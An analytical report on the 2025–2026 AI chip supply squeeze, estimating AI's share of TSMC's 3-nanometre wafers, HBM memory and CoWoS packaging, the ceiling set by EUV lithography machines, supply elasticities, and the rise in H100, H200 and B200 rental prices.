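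Even so, the number of wafers used for AI has clearly grown. By SemiAnalysis' count, TSMC shipped about 1.19 million N3 wafers in 2025. If it shipped the same number in 2026, AI's share of just under 60% would be about 700,000 wafers, compared with the 380,000 to 400,000 that Epoch's four designers used across all advanced nodes in 2025. AI's 2026 total is probably higher than that, because TSMC has been adding N3 capacity and Blackwell, which doesn't use N3, was still expected to outsell Rubin that year.

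The projection of 86% for 2027 needs a little more caution. Phone makers were already planning to move their best processors to the 2-nanometre node, so some of them would have left N3 even without pressure from AI. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think the shortage is speeding up the move. AI's share of N3 can therefore rise faster than its overall share of advanced capacity.

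#### Figures from late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 69% of its wafer revenue from its three newest nodes: 8% from 2-nanometre chips, 33% from 3-nanometre and 28% from 5-nanometre (Toyo Keizai, *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*, 2026). If AI accounted for just under 60% of the 3-nanometre revenue, that alone was nearly 20% of all wafer revenue and about 28% of revenue from the three nodes.

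This estimate leaves out every AI chip on the 5-nanometre node, including Blackwell, but includes host processors and networking chips. It also applies a model of the whole year to one quarter. Still, AI's share of advanced logic in late 2026 was probably at least 25%, so Epoch's 12% for 2025 is out of date for use in the price formula. With a share of 25%, tripling AI demand would raise total demand at the old price by 50%, compared with 24% at a share of 12%.

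TSMC's sales by type of customer point the same way but are harder to interpret. High-performance computing, or HPC, rose from 58% of revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 29% to 21%. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that HPC covers demanding computing work of all kinds, not just AI. If the rest of HPC had stayed at its average 2025 level, AI accelerators would have made up about 42% of TSMC's revenue in that quarter. Wei says AI is also increasing demand for ordinary server processors, so the true figure is probably lower.

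Focus Taiwan, citing TrendForce, reported in September that TSMC was using all its 3- and 5-nanometre capacity to meet demand for AI servers.

#### How fast AI demand has grown at TSMC

The longest series comes from TSMC. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that the company projects 11-fold growth in demand for AI accelerator wafers over those four years, or 82% a year. TSMC also expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. The 11-fold figure describes demand, so TSMC's output of AI wafers may have grown less.

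TSMC underestimated how quickly AI's share of its revenue would grow. AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2023, and Wei expected a share in the "low teens" within five years, according to The Next Platform's *AI Is A Modest*. AI accelerators passed that level by 2025. The company had assumed that AI revenue would grow by nearly 50% a year, the same rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for Nvidia in their 0.5% estimate.

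In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by 55% to 60% a year between 2024 and 2029, and that its total revenue would grow by about 25% a year. If those rates applied from 2025 onwards, AI's share of TSMC's revenue would rise from the high teens to around 45% in 2029. By July, TSMC had raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 from close to 30% to slightly more than 40%, as Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

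AI's share of industry revenue has probably changed as well. Deloitte's forecast of a 50% share assumes nearly $500 billion of AI chip sales in a $975 billion market. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026 were already equivalent to about $460 billion a year, although that figure includes whole servers and networking equipment.

### Whether a fall in AI sales would leave factories idle

Deloitte applies the small-share argument to a fall in AI sales rather than a rise. It considers those sales safe for 2026, because customers have already placed the orders, but thinks they could fall short in 2027 or 2028. Data centres might earn too little or fail to get enough electricity, more efficient models might need fewer chips, or cheaper competitors might push prices down.

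Deloitte expects any of these to hurt chip companies' revenue and share prices. But because AI chips use so little capacity, it thinks that factories probably wouldn't go idle and that companies that make chips or chipmaking tools would feel relatively little effect. It makes an exception for certain kinds of packaging, memory, power and communications chips.

How well this holds for each input depends on AI's share. The table shows how much total demand would fall if AI demand halved and no other buyer took its place:

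| Input | AI's share | Fall in total demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wafers | under 0.2% (2024) | under 0.1% |
| Advanced logic | 10% to 12% (2025) | 5% to 6% |
| Advanced logic | at least 25% (late 2026, estimated above) | at least 12% |
| DRAM wafers, counting only HBM | 22% to 28% (2026) | 11% to 14% |
| N3 wafers | just under 60% (2026) | just under 30% |
| HBM and CoWoS | about 90% (2025) | about 45% |

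Deloitte is clearly right about the world's wafers as a whole, and also right about factories on older nodes, which make few AI processors. In 2025 its claim was reasonable for advanced logic too, since TSMC's output could easily vary by 5% or 6% for reasons other than AI. By 2026 the claim no longer held for N3, which Deloitte doesn't list as an exception.

A factory that loses AI orders may still find other customers. When N3 is full, phone and PC makers can't get all the wafers they want, and some would take the freed capacity. Memory makers could likewise switch HBM lines to ordinary DRAM. Nobody outside AI has much use for CoWoS packaging on this scale, so those lines would be the most likely to stand idle.

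Deloitte's reasoning is weakest for companies that sell chipmaking tools. Their orders depend on how much new capacity chipmakers want, and AI's share of existing production is a poor guide to that. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. By July, it had raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% for advanced processes, citing demand that included the new market for AI agents. TSMC expects AI accelerators to contribute more to its revenue growth than any other product. If AI demand stopped growing but didn't fall, TSMC's existing lines could stay full while it cancelled much of its planned expansion.

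## How far chipmaking capacity can shift to AI

When AI companies want more chips than manufacturers planned for, the extra capacity can come from other buyers or from new factories. New factories take years to build, so nearly all the extra capacity in the first year or two comes from other buyers. Processors, memory and packaging differ a lot in how easily a production line can switch products and how much output is lost in the switch.

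### Phone wafers on the same node

Capacity is simplest to shift between two products on the same node. TSMC can make iPhone processors and Rubin GPUs on the same N3 machines by changing the masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern), so each phone wafer it gives up frees capacity for one AI wafer.

Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to start 437,000 N3 wafers for phone makers in 2026. If TSMC used a quarter of those wafers for AI chips instead, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Shifting 5% would yield about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

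A quarter of the phone wafers is about 109,000, so the estimate implies only six or seven Rubins per wafer, compared with 19 B200s on the earlier figures. This is probably because a Rubin system also needs N3 wafers for its Vera processors and network switches. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel gives a consistent figure of about 55,000 N3 wafers for each gigawatt of Rubin systems (chip analysts often measure AI hardware by the electricity it draws). Shifting the 109,000 wafers would therefore add about 2 gigawatts.

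The switch would probably have little effect on prices. AI was already due to use roughly 700,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and the switch would add about 16%. TSMC expects demand for AI wafers to have grown 82% a year since 2022, and at that rate demand grows 16% in three months. The extra Rubins would also raise the industry's 2026 demand for HBM by about 5%, and they would need packaging.

Some of this switching happens without anyone outbidding phone makers. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few per cent in 2026, but expensive memory was raising phone prices, and by March Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall in sales of more than 10%. Fewer phones need fewer processors, so the memory shortage frees some logic wafers. The planned move of phone processors to the 2-nanometre node, N2, also frees capacity on N3.

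TSMC doesn't simply sell the freed wafers to the highest bidder. Nvidia secured most of its N3 supply by placing early orders that it couldn't cancel. When Google later asked for more, TSMC said that 2026 was sold out but that it could perhaps find another 5% to 10%, according to Patel, who admits that he pieced this story together from supply-chain data. He adds that TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for Graviton, an ordinary server processor, than for Trainium, its AI chip, because it considers ordinary processors a steadier business. So AI customers come ahead of phone makers, but not ahead of everyone. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon did get more 3-nanometre capacity later in the year.

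Patel says no phone and PC capacity is left to shift to AI. That is too strong for 2026, given the 437,000 phone wafers in his company's model. It may be about right for 2027, when, in the same model, only 14% of N3 is left for everything other than AI.

TSMC can also move capacity between nodes. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that it has been converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre (N3) wafers, and that it shares work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines (transcribed in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 above 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Part of this gain takes capacity from other AI chips, because Nvidia's Blackwell uses a version of the 5-nanometre process.

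### Whether older fabs could help

Chip factories, or fabs, that run older nodes are in theory a much bigger reserve. Patel's interviewer argued for using them. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and an early Blackwell does a little over 1,000. Only one full node change separates the two chips, and part of the threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse in a new 7-nanometre chip. If the world has about as many 7-nanometre wafers as 3-nanometre ones and each is worth half as much, those fabs might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI capacity.

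Fifty gigawatts looks too high for a single year of 7-nanometre production. The interviewer guessed that output is 150,000 wafers a month. If each counts as half an N3 wafer, a year's output equals 900,000 N3 wafers, or about 16 gigawatts at 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt. Reaching 50 gigawatts would take about three years of that output, with no wafers left for current buyers.

Patel objects that comparing performance on 16-bit numbers favors the old chip, because Nvidia now designs for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. More importantly, large models don't run on one chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one model over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let more of the work happen inside one chip, where data moves fastest. In Patel's example, Blackwell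 performs about 20 times better than Hopper (the H100's generation) when generating text at 100 tokens a second, although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

The example doesn't quite prove the point, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing. Nvidia got that twentyfold gain from networking, packaging and design, and some of it would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel agrees that packaging can help, since Huawei already joins two dies in one package to make up for its older process. But with weaker dies, the same work takes more dies, packages and electricity, and packaging is scarce too. He thinks companies might still turn to the old fabs if computing became valuable enough to justify the cost. For now, the 7-nanometre lines seem better used to relieve the newer ones, as TSMC is doing.

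### What a switch to HBM costs in ordinary memory

Memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but each bit of HBM takes three or four times as much wafer area.

HBM makes up about 8.75 of every 100 memory bits that buyers want. If memory makers doubled HBM output without adding wafers, and each extra HBM bit displaced three ordinary bits, they would gain 8.75 HBM bits and lose 26.25 ordinary ones. The supply of ordinary memory would fall by 29%, and the total number of bits by 17.5%. If each extra HBM bit displaced four ordinary bits, the supply of ordinary memory would fall by 38%.

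This changes how much relief to expect from weak phone and PC sales. By the estimate from Chiam and colleagues mentioned earlier, a 25% cut in consumer shipments frees ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand. Converting the wafers behind that memory gives far less HBM:

| Cut in consumer device shipments | Ordinary memory freed, relative to 2026 HBM demand | Extra HBM at 3 to 1 | Extra HBM at 4 to 1 |
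| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 160% | 53% | 40% |

Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10% to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it. In his interview the same month, Patel projected a larger fall, with phone sales dropping from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. The share of phone memory freed would be smaller than the share of sales lost, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap models, which hold less memory.

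Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they used to. HBM once earned much better margins than ordinary DRAM, but DRAM prices have risen so fast that margins on ordinary DRAM now match or exceed those on HBM sold under existing contracts. AI buyers who want more HBM will probably have to pay higher prices when they negotiate contracts for 2027. Converted lines also may not produce the HBM they want, because Nvidia is asking for HBM4 that moves about 11 gigabits a second through each connection, and memory makers struggle to reach that speed with acceptable yields.

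Could AI chips use ordinary DRAM instead? It would stretch the wafers three or four times further, and an AI agent that works unattended for hours may not need a fast reply. The difficulty is the edge of the chip, where all the connections to memory have to fit. An HBM4 stack takes up about 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

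Ordinary DDR5 memory fits 64 to 128 connections in the same space and delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel adds that an AI company could already cut its prices four- or fivefold by running models at half speed on existing hardware, but none does because nobody wants a slow model. He is guessing about customers, who might accept slower models if a shortage lasted long enough.

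Memory makers aren't adding capacity quickly either. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, expected them to spend 29% more on equipment in 2026, but projected that their capacity on 300-millimetre wafers, the largest standard size, would grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month to 4.2 million in 2027. These figures include flash storage as well as DRAM. Much of the money goes into newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer, so the supply of bits should grow faster than the 2% growth in wafer capacity, although HBM offsets some of that gain.

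Converting other kinds of fab to DRAM takes a long time because DRAM needs such a different mix of tools. To try to save time, Micron bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips. Apart from that, Patel doesn't expect meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

### Packaging has to be built

CoWoS packaging has no large group of other buyers to take capacity from, so almost all the growth has to come from new lines. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report, says capacity will reach an estimated 130,000 at the end of 2026 and that TSMC plans 260,000 by 2028. For 2027, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000. On these figures, capacity nearly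 doubles in both 2025 and 2026, and if the projections hold, growth will slow to about 54% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

Packaging can grow this fast because it is simpler than making the chips. Chen puts lead times for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, while a new fab takes two to three years. The equipment is also cheap by the industry's standards. SEMI (2026) forecast worldwide sales of assembly and packaging tools at $6.7 billion in 2026, about 4% of all spending on chipmaking equipment.

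Packaging still held back output in late 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues had described CoWoS as tight but easing, and they pointed out that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging than its N3 wafers could fill. But Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) reports that Wei called capacity "extremely tight" in July, and Chen found it still short in September. By November the wait had grown to eight months, according to Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*, which cites a Taiwanese newspaper. TSMC's finance chief puts it more mildly in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), saying that demand remains strong and that the company will work with customers to secure enough capacity.

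The shortage may well last through 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES estimates customers' CoWoS demand that year at 2.165 million wafers, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers during the year, it would average 165,000, about 8% below demand.

Other companies can take some of the overflow. DIGITIMES expects two outside packagers, ASE and Amkor, to handle 466,000 wafers of similar work in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. Much of this will be server processors, including Nvidia's Vera, which leaves more of TSMC's lines for GPUs. Intel's rival technology, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the base. Some of Amazon's Trainium3 chips should use it in the first half of 2027, and Google's TPU v9 in the first half of 2028.

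Designers have to plan such a move well ahead, and the new supplier has to deliver. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB and then couldn't get enough of it, and he hinted that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. DIGITIMES still expects TSMC to package 86% of high-end AI chips in 2027.

### What it takes to add capacity

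A manufacturer that wants to make more wafers first needs cleanroom space, a nearly dust-free factory hall for its machines. In early 2026, cleanroom space was the main limit on both logic and memory production. Chipmakers could order more tools, but they had nowhere to put them. Patel says the air in a fab changes completely every three seconds, and he considers fabs the most complex buildings in the world.

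The chipmaker then has to install its tools. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is so large that ASML builds and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and then reassembles and retests it. This alone takes many months, and the chipmaker still needs time to raise output after the first wafers come out.

These delays explain why the large investments of 2026 added little to supply that year. Wei said in January that the year's spending would contribute almost nothing in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that he was building for 2028 and 2029. Two months earlier, he had told an industry dinner that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its main customers planned to use, according to *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

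By October TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction. Normally it stops adding capacity to a node once the node has reached its target, but it has made an exception for N3:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
| --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

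Forecasts of how fast capacity will grow depend heavily on which wafers they count. SEMI (2025) expected capacity to grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to 2028 across all 300-millimetre wafers, and about 14% a year for nodes of 7 nanometres and below. Reuters reports that TSMC plans to expand its 2-nanometre and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028.

The 7% figure is far too low for AI because it includes factories that will never make an AI processor. The 70% figure starts from a small base, so it is too high for advanced capacity as a whole. N2 brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phone makers are taking much of its early output.

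SEMI's 14% is the closest of the three, but it is now out of date. SEMI forecast that the whole industry would add capacity for 240,000 advanced wafers a month between 2026 and 2028. JPMorgan now expects TSMC alone to add 117,000 a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual pace, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. Even so, the bank expects the shortage to grow.

Other chipmakers are building too. *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러* (박, 2026) reports an October SEMI count of 13 new fabs or lines starting up in 2026 and 23 in 2027, with construction starting on another 20 in 2026.

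When so many companies expand at once, shortages can appear in inputs that have little to do with AI. Formosa Sumco, which makes blank silicon wafers, said in November that its lines were full and that it was rationing the smaller 200-millimetre size. Chipmakers use those wafers to make the power-management chips that AI servers need. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* (2026), the company also said that earlier plans often failed to allow for logic, HBM and CoWoS all growing together.

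### A ceiling from lithography machines

Patel expects the main limit to move from cleanrooms to ASML's EUV machines around 2028 or 2029. His estimate of the most AI hardware those machines could support in 2030 takes five steps:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
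3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
4. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, which brings the total to about 700.
5. 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

This assumes that every machine is used for AI. If half were still used for phones, PCs and other products, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts a year. The United States alone was adding about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, so even the lower ceiling allows a lot of growth. But going from 20 to 100 in four years means growing by about 50% a year, which is slower than the recent growth in demand for AI wafers, about 80% a year.

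The estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. It could be too low because Patel leaves out improvements in the machines, and newer ones work faster. Memory makers also hope to introduce three-dimensional DRAM around the end of the decade, which would give many more bits per EUV pass. Later AI chips may do more work per gigawatt, so the ceiling applies to current hardware. The estimate could be too high because the oldest machines process fewer than 75 wafers an hour, and some of the 700 will have arrived too late in 2030 to contribute much.

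ASML can't easily build more machines. Each one needs a light source that hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times, about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and two stages that move in opposite directions while staying aligned to within a few nanometres. Perhaps fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss can make these mirrors. ASML's supply chain includes over ten thousand companies, and many would have to expand together.

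Money is a surprisingly weak incentive here. The 3.5 ASML machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times as much for the machines with a fairly small effect on their total costs. But ASML has never raised its prices by more than it improved the machine, so its suppliers have little indication of how much buyers would pay. Patel suggests offering ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years' time, though he doubts it would agree.

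### Why manufacturers hold back

Contract chipmakers have mostly fixed costs. If demand disappeared, TSMC would still have to pay for the fabs it had built, and its idle lines would push prices down for years. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei saying that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster".

Past gluts make this worry reasonable. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, which is a large part of why memory was so short three years later. TSMC sharply increased its investment in 2021, during the pandemic shortage, then cut it in both 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies began spending heavily after the release of ChatGPT.

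Patel says that each company in the supply chain also plans for less demand than its customer forecasts. If an AI company needs a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for fewer still. The suppliers furthest from the AI company have the longest lead times.

*TSMC Risk*, a Stratechery article, argues from the buyers' side that when TSMC builds too little, the risk moves to the cloud companies, which lose sales because they don't have enough chips to serve customers. These losses are easy to overlook because they don't bankrupt anyone or appear in the accounts, but they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. The article argues that asking TSMC to expand won't help, because TSMC has already declined that risk. It says buyers should instead help make Samsung and Intel real competitors, because only the fear of losing customers to them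 would persuade TSMC to expand.

This argument is right about who bears the risk, but buyers can do more than it suggests without a rival to TSMC. They can take the risk back by signing orders they can't cancel, paying deposits and committing for several years, as Nvidia has done. Moving to another manufacturer takes years of design work, and wafers are such a small part of an AI system's cost that a cheaper supplier saves little if its chips are worse. Some TSMC customers have started to evaluate Intel and Samsung anyway, according to JPMorgan.

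TSMC became bolder during 2026 after making its own checks on demand. Wei spent months talking to his customers' customers, and TSMC sent teams to American data centres to see whether construction was on schedule and whether power was available. Even so, when it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% in October, it left that year's investment budget unchanged.

### How much supply responds to price

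A variant of the earlier price formula gives the elasticity of supply that AI buyers face. Let e be the elasticity of total output, d the elasticity of other buyers' demand and s AI's share. Then

elasticity of supply to AI = (e + (1 − s) × d) ÷ s

In the short run, e is close to zero for advanced logic because the fabs are full. The graphics-card shortage of 2021 suggested a d of about 0.4, which is used here as a rough stand-in for phone makers. In 2025, when AI used about 12% of advanced logic, the elasticity of supply to AI was therefore about 2.9, so AI companies would have had to raise the price by 3% or 4% to get 10% more wafers. On N3 in 2026, where AI's share is nearly 60%, the elasticity is about 0.3, and 10% more wafers would take a price rise of nearly 40%. With a share of 86% in 2027, the elasticity drops below 0.1. The elasticity falls because phone makers have fewer wafers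 left to give up, though their d is the same in each case.

TSMC doesn't let wafer prices move freely, so much of the adjustment happens through queues and allocation. The elasticity shows how hard it is to get more wafers, and that scarcity can raise prices further down the chain, such as the price of a finished chip or the hourly rate for renting one.

Memory prices move more freely, so they allow a rough estimate. Consumer memory prices quadrupled in late 2025. SEMI expects capacity to grow by about 2% in 2027, and Chiam and colleagues expected device shipments to fall by 10% to 15%. If price explains both changes, the elasticity of total supply (e) is about 0.02 and that of other buyers' demand (d) is about 0.1. HBM uses a quarter of DRAM wafers, so the elasticity of supply to AI is about 0.4. This leaves out gains in bits per wafer, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

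The short-run figures below come from the formula, except for the one on EUV machines. The long-run entries are judgements based on expansion plans:

| Input | Within a few months | Over three to five years | Reason for the long-run entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3 wafers | about 0.3 in 2026, under 0.1 in 2027 | probably above 1 until EUV machines run short | TSMC is adding capacity at two to three times its usual pace |
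| HBM | about 0.4 | perhaps around 1 | SEMI expects yearly sales of DRAM tools to double between 2025 and 2028, but each bit of HBM takes more and more wafer |
| CoWoS packaging | under 0.1 | well above 1 | capacity has nearly doubled each year, and outside packagers can help |
| EUV machines | close to 0 | probably below 1 | ASML expects to go from about 70 a year to just over 100 by 2030 |

Chipmakers have expanded capacity mostly in response to orders and forecasts, and less in response to prices. If prices rose but chipmakers came to doubt that demand would last, capacity could therefore grow less in the long run than these entries suggest.

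## What happened to chip and rental prices in 2026

The number of AI chips in use can't grow much within a few months, so a sudden rise in demand raises rents first. In 2026 the rent on the four-year-old H100 rose by roughly half, when it would normally have fallen. Rents on newer chips also rose, as did the purchase prices of some cards and of the memory used in them.

### How a rent forms

The owner of a GPU has to recover the cost of the money invested in it, the value it loses each year, and the cost of running it. When chips are plentiful, competition keeps the rent close to those costs. In a shortage the owner can also charge a scarcity premium:

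rent per hour = (cost of capital + loss of value + running costs, all per year) ÷ hours rented per year + scarcity premium

Patel puts the total cost of an H100, before any premium, at $1.40 an hour over five years. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* prices a server with eight H100s at $240,000, or $30,000 per GPU, which allows a rough breakdown of the $1.40. If the GPU is worth nothing after five years, it loses $6,000 a year, or $0.68 an hour. Interest at 10% on its average value of $15,000 adds $0.17. That leaves about $0.55 for the building, power, networking and staff. If the GPU stands idle a fifth of the time, the cost per rented hour rises from $1.40 to $1.75.

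Very little of the loss of value is physical wear. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites a supercomputing centre that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. GPUs lose value mainly because better ones come out. A renter who can choose freely between two generations will pay only as much per operation for the old chip as for the new one:

rent of old chip = rent of new chip × speed of old chip ÷ speed of new chip

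In Patel's example, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would then be worth $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. This is the pace of Moore's law, at which the rent halves in two years and falls another 29% in the third.

Owners who expect rents to fall by 29% a year have to earn most of their money early. To average $1.40 an hour over five years, they need about $2.50 in the first year and can accept about $0.60 in the fifth. A high rent on a new chip therefore doesn't by itself indicate scarcity.

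This assumes that renters can get the new chip. If they can't, Patel argues, an old chip's rent depends on what its output is worth, and better AI models raise that value. An H100 running GPT-5.4 produces more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than it did running GPT-4, and customers value those tokens more.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest consistent series covers one-year H100 contracts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out GPUs) and publishes the range that contains the middle half of prices. The table uses the midpoint of that range from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives the index's value for May 2026. The last column shows what the rent would be if it started at the same level and halved every two years.

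| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Rent on a Moore's law path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | $2.07 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $1.74 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.26 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $1.16 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.09 |
| May 2026 | $2.65 | $1.03 |

From early 2023 to October 2025 the rent fell by 21% a year, somewhat slower than Moore's law. It then rose by 56% in seven months, to more than two and a half times what it would have been had it followed Moore's law since early 2023. The gap only roughly measures how much scarcity added to the rent, because power and staff don't get cheaper as fast as chips, and the starting rent already reflected a shortage. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8 at the height of that shortage.

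Short-term rents moved more erratically. The startup Ornn publishes an index based on completed rentals. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents on this index fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, when the prices of one-year contracts were already rising. Ornn's H100 rent then jumped by 63% in the month to late May, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. It peaked at about $3.20 and soon fell to $2.63. According to an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a rival index from Silicon Data, which uses a much wider set of price listings, rose smoothly to almost the same level, $2.64.

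Rents kept rising after that. Ornn's H100 figure rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Silicon Data's figures rose from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 in August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The most recent reading is $2.95 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), but the article doesn't name its index, so the reading can't be used to extend any of these series.

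#### The October figures

Sternstein (2026) argued in October that GPUs were still not obsolete, writing in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The price figures came from Ornn, but two press accounts report them differently. Asianet Newsable reports that prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. The Russian article mentioned above gives increases of 54%, 143% and 111%.

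The Russian article may have misread the data. Its figures run from 9% to 143%, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a line that falls steadily to zero over six years. Asianet's account doesn't quite add up either. If the H200's rent had risen by 160% since January, it should have been more than 160% above any line that had been falling since then, but the range stops at 143%. The safest reading is that H100 rents rose by a third to a half and H200 rents by about 150%. A16z also has a stake in the data, since its crypto fund led Ornn's $33 million seed round, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*.

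#### Advertised and transacted rents

On 16 October an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate that week was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly, because they cover different sellers and periods. The advertised median is based on only 36 listings.

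List prices at the big cloud companies are higher still. According to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. The neoclouds Lambda, Runpod and Nebius also raised their list prices.

Advertised rates often lag behind the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers usually keep the price of on-demand rentals fixed until nearly all or too few of their GPUs are in use. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives extra weight to large clouds, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. The shortage began during those months, as one-year contracts rose from $1.85 to $2.35 and on-demand H100s sold out.

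### The rent per unit of computing

The table divides Ornn's rents on 7 September by each chip's speed at 16-bit precision to give the hourly price of computing. The H200 has the same speed as the H100 because it uses the same processor, but it has more and faster memory. The last column divides the rent by memory bandwidth, which is about 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200.

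| | Rent per hour | 16-bit speed | Rent per 1,000 TFLOP/s | Rent per terabyte a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $3.28 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | $3.28 | $0.98 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | $4.56 | $0.95 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | $3.00 | $0.84 |

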